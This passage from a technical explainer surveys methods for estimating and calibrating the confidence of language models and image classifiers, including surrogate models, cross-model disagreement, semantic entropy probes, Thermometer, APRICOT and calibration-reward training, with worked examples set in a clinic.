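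| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 most, because that model's stated confidence was almost useless. For GPT-4, the surrogate alone was barely better than the model's stated confidence, and only the mixture was clearly better. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise another measure, average accuracy across coverage levels, which rose from 80.5% to 82.1% with the surrogate and 83.4% with the mixture.

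Part of the mixture's benefit comes from breaking ties. GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, so its score alone couldn't rank those questions against each other. Adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability gave nearly every question a different score, and achieved 86% of the best mixture's gain on the coverage measure.

A surrogate can be much weaker than the main model. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly, yet its probabilities were about as good as GPT-4's stated confidence or better. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a weak model can identify a hard question even when it can't answer it. Surrogates worked better when the two models tended to get the same questions right. The correlation between Llama 2's correctness and GPT-4's was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter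 version.

The method doesn't detect disagreement when both models are confident in different answers. If Llama 2 gives 95% to option B and GPT-4 chooses C, the surrogate score for GPT-4's answer is still 0.95. The user could instead use Llama 2's probability for C, which is at most 5%. That score would fall when the models disagree, but it would also penalise GPT-4's correct answers whenever Llama 2 is confidently wrong. Mixing the two scores, with weights fitted on labelled questions, would be close to an Asymmetric Duo.

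All three base models in these tests date from 2023. Later evidence that one language model can help judge another comes mostly from comparing their written answers, which doesn't require either model's probabilities.

### Disagreement between language models

Self-consistency measures how similar a language model's answers are when a user repeats a question, so it misses errors that the model makes every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with models from other companies. The method needs no labels or training.

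A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Let S_self be the average similarity among the base model's own answers, and S_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

self-inconsistency = 1 − S_self

cross-model disagreement = S_self − S_cross

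total = 1 − S_cross

Hamidieh and colleagues call self-inconsistency aleatoric uncertainty, disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and their sum total uncertainty. Suppose a model names the same wrong city ten times, so S_self is 1, while the other models name various cities and S_cross is 0.4. Self-inconsistency is 0, but disagreement and the total are both 0.6. On another question, the model gives several differently worded answers, with S_self at 0.70 and S_cross at 0.65. Self-inconsistency is then 0.30, disagreement 0.05 and the total 0.35. Total uncertainty therefore ranks the repeated wrong answer as the riskier of the two, while self-consistency alone would rank it as the safer.

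S_self cancels out of the sum, so the total depends only on how far the base model's answers are from the others. In the main experiments, the base model is one of the five models in the comparison group, so its self-consistency still makes up a fifth of the average.

Hamidieh and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the base model and an ideal model that answers with the true probabilities. Nobody has such a model, so they replace it with the average of the available ones. The base model's disagreement with that average measures lack of knowledge only if the average is close to the truth.

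#### Ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each served in turn as the base model. The total score and self-consistency both used ten answers per question, but the total score used two from each model and self-consistency used all ten from one model. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five base models.

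| Task | Self-inconsistency | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (search-engine questions) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
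| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total has the highest average on every task, but it did worse than self-consistency in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task, five of which used Llama as the base model. On GSM8K, for example, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models can make the score worse for a strong one.

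Some of the large gains are based on very few errors. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions per task, and the models got only three to seven wrong on CoQA and three to nine wrong in translation. A language model graded the answers against reference answers, and in a manual check on two other tasks, people disagreed with its grades in just under 6% of cases. If it was equally unreliable on CoQA, it could have made as many grading mistakes as there were real errors. The gain on HotpotQA is better supported because every model made at least 29 errors.

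The method also helped with larger commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the total raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still not far above chance, which is 0.5.

#### Fewer answers, but not smaller models

The companions in the main experiments are about as large as the base model, so any saving comes from needing fewer answers. On TriviaQA, using one answer from each of the five models instead of 20 from the base model alone raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.87 for Mistral and from 0.81 to 0.89 for Llama. The size of this advantage is uncertain because Hamidieh and colleagues' tables differ. With two answers per model, Llama's AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.78 in one table and 0.87 in another.

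Loading five models also takes time. On a single graphics card, a TriviaQA run took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one, for the same number of answers. When each of the five models had its own card, the run took about 78 seconds.

Two smaller experiments used companions less than half the size of the main model. A single auxiliary model 0.43 times the size of Mistral still improved on self-consistency, though larger ones helped more on TriviaQA. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters also improved the score for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA. A clinic that uses a language model to answer questions could therefore start with one small companion and test whether a larger one is worth the cost.

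#### Open-ended tasks

Two models can appear to disagree when they only word an answer differently or give different valid answers. Two good summaries of an article, for example, may select different facts, so their similarity is low even though neither is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement alone detected errors best on tasks where the models tended to succeed on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. On such tasks, the models agree on one right answer and give varied answers when they are wrong.

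Disagreement can be a weak signal even when a question has a single right answer. On its own, it had an AUROC of only 0.53 on mathematics problems and search-engine questions. It was just as weak on summaries, yet the total still beat self-consistency by 0.10 there. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* advises that the method suits questions with a unique correct answer, but these results make that a rough guide, and a user should test the method on the task at hand.

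#### Other ways to use disagreement

Hamidieh and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Xue and colleagues that consults a single verifier model only when the base model's self-consistency is intermediate. This saves queries but misses errors that the base model repeats confidently. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best when the base model was confident, including among the 5% of answers with the highest self-consistency.

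The other models can also be copies of the base model with random noise added to their weights, as in a variant of another 2025 method. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this and found smaller gains than with models from other companies. Noisy copies share the base model's training data and probably many of its errors. Hamidieh told MIT News that the team had tried many more complex approaches before settling on models from different companies.

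### Errors that the models share

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In the clinic's 1,000 photographs, the classifier made 100 errors and the companion 200. If the errors were independent, the two models would share 20. Suppose instead that they share 50 and give the same wrong diagnosis each time. Disagreement then catches only 50 of the classifier's errors and raises 150 false alarms.

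| Identical shared errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors among flagged cases | Error rate when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent) | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 80 | 20 | 120 | 14% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 11.1% |

The number of false alarms falls as the models share more errors, so a doctor who sees fewer disagreements might wrongly conclude that the classifier has improved. The same problem affects estimates of a model's overall accuracy based on how often it disagrees with another model. Once the models share 88 or more errors, reviewing the disagreements finds fewer errors than reviewing the same number of random cases.

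Sharing 50 errors corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25 between the two models' errors, compared with 0.39 between those of GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2. With the clinic's error rates, a correlation of 0.39 would mean about 67 shared errors, though disagreement would still flag any errors where the two models gave different wrong answers.

Correlation with the larger model was an advantage for Shrivastava and colleagues' surrogates, but it is a weakness when disagreement is the signal. A surrogate's confidence can fall on a hard question even if both models choose the same wrong answer, whereas disagreement detects an error only if the answers differ. A companion that finds the same questions hard as the larger model is therefore useful for its probabilities, while a companion used for disagreement should have different gaps in its knowledge.

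#### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions), the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options), it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

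Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs with the same base architecture. But a companion from another company may still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

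Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure compares observed agreement c_obs with the agreement c_exp expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

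A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the models' probabilities, but the formula also works with only their answers.

Suppose the clinic's two models choose among four diagnoses. If they were independent, both would be right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. In a third of the cases where both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong diagnosis by chance, so c_exp is about 0.727. If both models are right on 750 of 1,000 photographs and give the same wrong diagnosis on 50, c_obs is 0.80 and κ is 0.27.

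Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

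If the trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but disagreement will catch a smaller share of them. Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so current models need new measurements.

Multiple-choice tests may also overstate the problem for written answers, which can be wrong in more ways. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examines whether patterns in models' errors come from shared gaps in knowledge, and points to shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for certain answer letters as other sources. Two models that both tend to choose "A" on questions they can't answer would agree without sharing a false belief. Shuffling the options separately for each model should remove this kind of agreement.

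A team can check for shared errors by labelling a random sample of cases on which its models agree, since labelling only the disagreements would not reveal them. In a sample of 200 such cases, the clinic would expect to find about 5 errors if the models' errors were independent and about 13 if the models shared 50 errors.

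## Adding a companion to a language model

Comparing answers from several language models means running all of them on every question. A companion attached to one model takes much less computation, but the methods for image classifiers need some changes because a language model writes text instead of choosing among seven diagnoses.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose the clinic uses a language model to answer patients' questions, and a patient asks how often to take a tablet. The model might give a probability of 0.4 to "twice a day", 0.3 to "two times daily", 0.2 to "every 12 hours" and 0.1 to everything else. The most likely wording has a probability of only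 0.4, but the first three wordings all give the same advice, and their probabilities add up to 0.9.

People also use one model for many tasks, and they often lack the labelled answers that temperature scaling would need for a new task. Training the model several times to form an ensemble takes too much computation. Dropout isn't always an option either. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) tried to switch it on in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but the predictions didn't vary at all.

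### One temperature for each task

Thermometer is a companion that predicts a suitable temperature for a task from its questions alone. Several of its developers also worked on the Dirichlet companion. They start with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the probability of that letter serves as the confidence score. Calibrating a new task takes four steps:

1. Run the base model on some questions from the task and keep its final features φ(x) for each one. These are the numbers from which the model computes its logits for the next token.
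2. Pass each set of features through a small network ψ, which outputs one positive number.
3. Average these numbers to get the task's temperature, τ = (1/N) Σ_n ψ(φ(x_n)).
4. Divide the model's logits by τ for every question in the task.

If three questions give 1.8, 2.3 and 1.9, for example, the temperature is 2.0.

Training ψ requires labelled questions from other tasks. At each step, the training program picks one of these tasks at random, takes a batch of its questions and predicts a temperature from their features. It then checks how much probability the base model gives to the correct answers at that temperature, and adjusts ψ to raise it. Over K training tasks, the objective is to maximise

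Σ_k [ Σ_n log p(y_n | x_n, τ_k) + λ · log p(τ_k) ]

The first term is the log-likelihood that ordinary temperature scaling also maximises. Here, however, ψ predicts τ_k without access to the answers, so it has to learn which kinds of question call for a higher or lower temperature. The second term favours temperatures near 1, which would leave the model's predictions unchanged, and discourages very large ones. Its weight λ is only 0.01, but training became unstable without this term.

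The average in step 3 comes from treating each question as separate evidence about the temperature. Each question contributes a normal distribution centred on ψ(φ(x_n)) with fixed variance ε. The product of N such distributions is a normal distribution centred on the average of their means, with variance ε/N. With ε = 0.01 and the 1,533 questions of a professional law test, the standard deviation is about 0.003, so a single number describes the temperature well enough.

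In practice, the user needs far fewer questions. Average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 0.081 when the temperature came from one question, 0.074 with 16 and 0.078 with 128. These differences are within the margin of error. Thermometer slows the base model by only about 0.5%, and like all temperature scaling, it leaves the chosen answers unchanged.

#### Free-form answers

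Shen, Das and colleagues turn free-form answers into multiple choice. The model first answers the question in as few words as possible. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is correct, with "Yes" and "No" as options. The probability the model gives "Yes" is the confidence score, which Thermometer corrects in the usual way.

This approach works only as well as the model can judge its own answers. Llama 2 judged between 71% and 89% of its answers correctly, depending on the dataset. The labels used to calculate these figures are also lenient. An answer counts as correct if it shares one word with the reference answer, so "March 1962" would pass when the right answer is "March 1926".

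#### Calibration on three benchmarks

Shen, Das and colleagues tested Thermometer on MMLU, on 23 multiple-choice tasks from the more varied BIG-bench, and on six sets of free-form reading questions from MRQA. For MMLU and BIG-bench, they trained it on every task but one and tested it on the one left out. MRQA already had separate training and test datasets. The table gives average ECE.

| Base model and benchmark | No correction | One fixed temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature fitted on the task's own labels |
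|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama 2 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama 2 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Thermometer, which predicts a temperature for each subject, improved Llama 2's calibration on all 57 MMLU subjects, but a simpler method achieves most of the improvement. A fixed temperature fitted on the other subjects lowered average ECE by 0.141, and Thermometer lowered it by another 0.041. On BIG-bench, Thermometer did no better than a fixed temperature for Llama 2, but improved on it by 0.043 for FLAN-T5. A team with labelled data from other tasks should therefore try a fixed temperature first.

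Both approaches were better than asking the model how confident it was. Llama 2's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.315 on MMLU, worse than the ECE of its uncorrected probabilities.

Thermometer needs a variety of training tasks. Its expected calibration error on MMLU fell sharply when the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly as the number rose to 56. A team with labels for the new task can use ordinary temperature scaling instead, but Shen, Das and colleagues found that this did worse than Thermometer when the team had fewer than about thirty labelled questions.

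#### From a 7B model to a 70B model

A temperature predicted with a small model can also improve the calibration of a larger one from the same family. Shen, Das and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict a temperature for each MMLU subject, then applied it to the logits of the 13-billion and 70-billion versions, which improved the calibration of both. Temperatures predicted with the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 also improved the calibration of related models with 11 and 20 billion parameters.

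The companion uses the smaller model's features as input, so the larger model only has to supply probabilities. In principle, a user could therefore calibrate a vendor's model through an API, if the API returns probabilities and a smaller model from the same family is openly available. But all of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and two models of different sizes may need different temperatures if their developer trains them differently. With newer models, it would be worth checking the result on some labelled questions.

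### What one temperature per task cannot do

Like ordinary temperature scaling, Thermometer gives every question in a task the same temperature, so it can't pick out wrong answers any better than the base model's own probabilities do.

Using a separate temperature for each task can improve the ranking when a reviewer pools answers from different tasks. Suppose the model is about 90% confident on both law and biology questions, but is right on only 50% of the law questions and 85% of the biology questions. A higher temperature for law moves the law answers towards the bottom of the combined list, where the reviewer will check them first. The reviewer still doesn't know which of the law answers are wrong.

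A separate temperature for each question could change the ranking within a task. When Shen, Das and colleagues tried this, calibration was slightly worse than with one temperature per task. They didn't report AUROC for either version, so it isn't clear whether the ranking improved.

### Semantic entropy

To find individual errors, a user needs a signal that varies from answer to answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) computes it in three steps.

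They first sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness that the answers can differ. Next, they group the answers by meaning. Another language model checks whether one answer entails the other, which means that the second must be true if the first is. If the entailment holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups:

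H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of the answers in group c.

If all ten answers say to take the tablet twice a day, they form one group and the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If seven say twice a day, two say once a day and one says three times a day, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten give different advice, the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

The method needs neither labels nor access to the model's probabilities, but sampling five to ten answers to each question takes about five to ten times as much computation as generating one.

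### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

Kossen and colleagues avoid the repeated sampling by training a companion to predict its result. Their semantic entropy probe is a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on the base model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

To train the probe, researchers ask the model a question, take its most likely answer and store the hidden state. They then sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy. They choose a threshold that divides the training questions into a high and a low group so that the entropies within each group are as similar as possible. The probe learns to predict the group from the hidden state. Although training requires eleven answers per question, the trained probe needs only one answer to a new question and adds almost no computation.

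The hidden states contain information about semantic entropy. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse. A system could use such a probe to decline a question without generating an answer.

Some of the highest values are less impressive than they look. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, includes many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few different answers are possible. A probe can therefore score well on BioASQ just by recognising the type of question.

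A further experiment suggests that the probes also respond to the information available to the model. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each trivia question with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

#### How well the probes detect errors

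Kossen and colleagues tested how well their probes, which learn to predict semantic entropy without any correctness labels, detect wrong answers. They compared these probes with accuracy probes, which have the same form but learn from labels for right and wrong answers. On the tasks used for training, the two kinds did about equally well, with an average difference in AUROC for detecting errors of −0.02 to 0.03 across models.

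On new tasks, semantic entropy probes did better than the accuracy probes for every model tested. The average lead in AUROC was 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.077 for Llama 2 7B and 0.062 for Llama 3 70B, which answered in full sentences. Sampling ten answers and computing the semantic entropy directly still worked better than either kind of probe.

Kossen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why semantic entropy probes do better than accuracy probes. Semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so it may be easier to predict from the hidden state than correctness, which depends on outside facts and sometimes on faulty labels. An accuracy probe may also learn patterns that hold only in its training data, such as the model's weakness on a certain topic.

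Because training a probe requires no labels, the clinic could also train one on its own patients' questions, as long as it runs a model whose hidden states it can read. The probe would then not have to transfer to a new task, an advantage these tests don't measure.

#### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero for a false answer that the model always gives, so even a probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly is limited in how well it can detect errors. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same answer to each of them. It gets the other 30 wrong, and its answers vary on 20 of these but stay the same on each of the other 10. A randomly chosen error has higher entropy than a correct answer two thirds of the time and ties with it one third of the time. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83. Any threshold low enough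 to catch the 10 repeated errors would also flag every correct answer.

Like disagreement between models, the entropy can be high when several different answers are right, such as when a patient asks for a food rich in iron.

### Companions that learn from correct and incorrect answers

A companion trained on correctness labels can help detect some errors that the base model makes repeatedly, as can checking where the base model disagrees with other companies' models. If the base model is often wrong about rare drug interactions, the labels will show this even if it gives the same answer each time it is asked a question.

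#### A companion that reads only text

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) introduced APRICOT in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. It needs no access to the base model's features or probabilities, so it works with a service that returns only text. The companion is DeBERTaV3, a language model much smaller than the base models. It takes the question and the base model's answer and returns a confidence score.

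Ulmer and colleagues train the companion on the base model's accuracy across groups of similar questions, rather than directly on whether each answer was right or wrong. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group similar questions, and use the share the base model got right in each group as the target for every question in it. If the model gets seven of ten questions about African capitals right, the target is 0.7 for all ten, including the three it gets wrong. The companion learns to minimise the squared difference between its score and the target.

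The training set for each task had about 12,000 questions. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions, and CoQA, which has questions about passages. "Answer probability" is the probability the base model assigns to the wording of its own answer, adjusted for length.

| Base model and task | Base model's accuracy | Stated percentage | Answer probability | APRICOT |
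|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 44% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

APRICOT had the highest AUROC in every row, with large gains on CoQA and small ones on TriviaQA. For both models, its calibration error (ECE) was lower than the answer probability's on CoQA but higher on TriviaQA (0.09 against 0.05 for Vicuna, and 0.06 against 0.04 for GPT-3.5).

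A version trained on right and wrong labels for individual answers ranked errors equally well on CoQA and somewhat worse on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.65 for GPT-3.5. It was also worse calibrated in all four cases. But the calibration comparison isn't quite fair, because Ulmer and colleagues weighted this version's training so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall, which shifts the predicted probabilities away from the true error rate.

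The companion performed fairly well even when given only the question, evidently because it learns which types of question the base model tends to get wrong. With the question alone, however, the companion can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and it may not help with types of question missing from the training set. Adding the base model's answer to the companion's input improved the results. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that APRICOT may be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

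#### Scores for single claims

A long answer can contain twenty correct statements and one false one, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which is false. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) therefore attaches a small module, called an uncertainty head, to the language model to score each claim separately. In one example, a text about a musician includes an invented number of Grammy awards, and the head is meant to flag only that claim.

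Checking claims by hand would be slow, so an automatic pipeline labels false claims in the base model's output, and the head learns from these labels. However, the head can also learn any mistakes the pipeline makes regularly. The base model doesn't change. Users don't need to train anything for Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, because the developers have published trained heads for them.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* reports better hallucination detection than earlier methods, both trained and untrained, on familiar and unfamiliar types of prompt. A clinic that adopts a published head depends on the result for unfamiliar prompts, since its questions will rarely resemble the training set.

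### New tasks and reasoning models

Other evidence on new tasks is less encouraging. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested several companions on a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The model was Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

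The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then trained three companions on the model's answers. One was a linear probe on the model's final layer. The other two were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, retrained as classifiers with different loss functions. These two are as large as the base model, so they show how well a companion can perform when compute is not a constraint.

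The table compares their scores on HotpotQA with the average over six other tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and science questions. The last row is for a second model, which Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence accurately.

| Confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
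| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Large classifier, log loss | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Large classifier, squared error | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence, calibration training | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, all three companions were much better calibrated than the model's own scores. On the new tasks, their ECE rose to between 0.24 and 0.38, and their AUROC was no higher than that of the answer probability, which requires no extra computation. AUROC fell more sharply when the training questions were mathematical. The two large classifiers scored 0.78 on familiar mathematics problems but only 0.55 and 0.57 on other tasks.

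A temperature could repair much of the poor calibration on a new task, but it couldn't repair an AUROC of 0.55.

Answer probability had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, at 0.72, despite its poor calibration. Damani and colleagues say it is poorly calibrated because a reasoning model usually settles on an answer in its chain of thought and then mostly copies it into the final answer, so the probability is close to 1. On mathematics problems, answer probability was nearly useless for ranking too, with an AUROC of 0.52. A score that works for a model without a chain of thought may therefore fail once the model starts to reason.

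The linear probe's weak result doesn't rule out other probes. Damani and colleagues read only the final layer, whereas Kossen and colleagues often found intermediate layers more informative for longer answers. The probe also learned from correctness labels. In Kossen and colleagues' comparison, probes trained on such labels transferred worse than semantic entropy probes, which Damani and colleagues didn't test.

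The report on uncertainty heads may be more favourable because the heads do the same job, checking factual claims, on every prompt. Moving from questions about paragraphs to mathematics is probably a larger change. Before using one of these companions on a new task, a team should measure the companion's AUROC on a labelled sample from that task.

### Training the model to state its own confidence

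The alternative is to make the base model report its own confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After its chain of thought, the model gives an answer, a written analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

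The squared term is the Brier score, which penalises the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

It isn't obvious that this reward keeps the model accurate. A model could avoid the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. For an answer that has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals

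p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

Since p² rises with p, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, while an honest guess with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.25 on average.

The logarithmic penalty that classifiers usually train on lacks this property. With it, the same honest guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

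#### Results

On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR was 62.1% accurate and had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the ordinary reasoning model. On the new tasks, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, clearly higher than any companion's. Its ECE was 0.21, slightly lower than the 0.24 of the better-calibrated of the two large classifiers.

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an April 2026 article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, says that RLCR also outperformed separately trained classifiers. This holds more for new tasks than for familiar ones. After training on mathematics, RLCR's AUROC on familiar problems was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifiers. A version first trained on 500 examples of written self-criticism matched the classifiers, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary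 reasoning model.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the written analysis or the new reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its doubts reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis reached 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis adds to it but makes answers longer, with an average of 249 tokens compared with 113 without it.

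Even after this training, the model's ECE on new tasks was 0.21, which is high. When it answered the same question several times, it also sometimes gave different answers, each with high confidence, so their probabilities added up to more than 1.

#### Who can use which method

RLCR changes the base model, so it suits developers who already plan to train a model with reinforcement learning. They can replace the reward and don't need a second model. For someone with a finished model, RLCR takes far more computation than training a probe. One pass through the 20,000 training questions, with 32 answers to each, requires generating 640,000 answers and updating all the model's weights. The clinic can't do this to a vendor's model.

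The two approaches can also be combined. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to judge the model's answers, with and without its written analysis. According to MIT EECS, the classifiers did better with the analysis, and smaller classifiers benefited most. A small companion may be unable to identify why a chain of reasoning is doubtful, but it can learn which expressions of doubt in the analysis tend to accompany errors.

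Ulmer and colleagues found something similar with APRICOT. The companion did better when its input included the base model's step-by-step reasoning. In some cases its calibration also improved when the input included the model's stated confidence, even though Vicuna's stated percentages were barely better than chance at ranking its answers. If the clinic's vendor offers a model that expresses uncertainty in its written output, a text-only companion could use that text without access to the model's internals.

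## Checking and repairing calibration when labels are scarce

The clinic can train some of these companions without labelling any of its own cases. But it needs labels to confirm that their scores are calibrated for its patients, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires the true diagnoses. Without labels, the clinic has to assume something about how its cases relate to cases with known diagnoses.

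### Why unlabelled cases can't settle the question

Suppose a simple classifier checks each photograph for a dark patch. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds one and a mole if it doesn't. Half of the vendor's photographs show melanomas, and the patch appears in 90% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles. A diagnosis of melanoma is right 82% of the time, and a diagnosis of mole 89% of the time. The classifier assigns these confidences to its diagnoses, so it is perfectly calibrated on the vendor's data.

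The patch appears in only 27% of the clinic's photographs, compared with 55% of the vendor's. This may be covariate shift, where a patch implies the same chance of melanoma as before but fewer of the clinic's patients have one. Or it may be label shift, where melanomas and moles each look the same as before but melanomas make up 10% of cases instead of 50%. Under label shift, most of the patches would be on moles.

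| | Vendor's data | Clinic, if covariate shift | Clinic, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a patch | 55% | 27% | 27% |
| Accuracy with a patch (stated confidence 82%) | 82% | 82% | 33% |
| Accuracy without a patch (stated confidence 89%) | 89% | 89% | 99% |
| Overall error rate | 15% | 13% | 19% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The unlabelled photographs would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which explanation is right. A companion model doesn't help, because it computes its scores from the same photographs.

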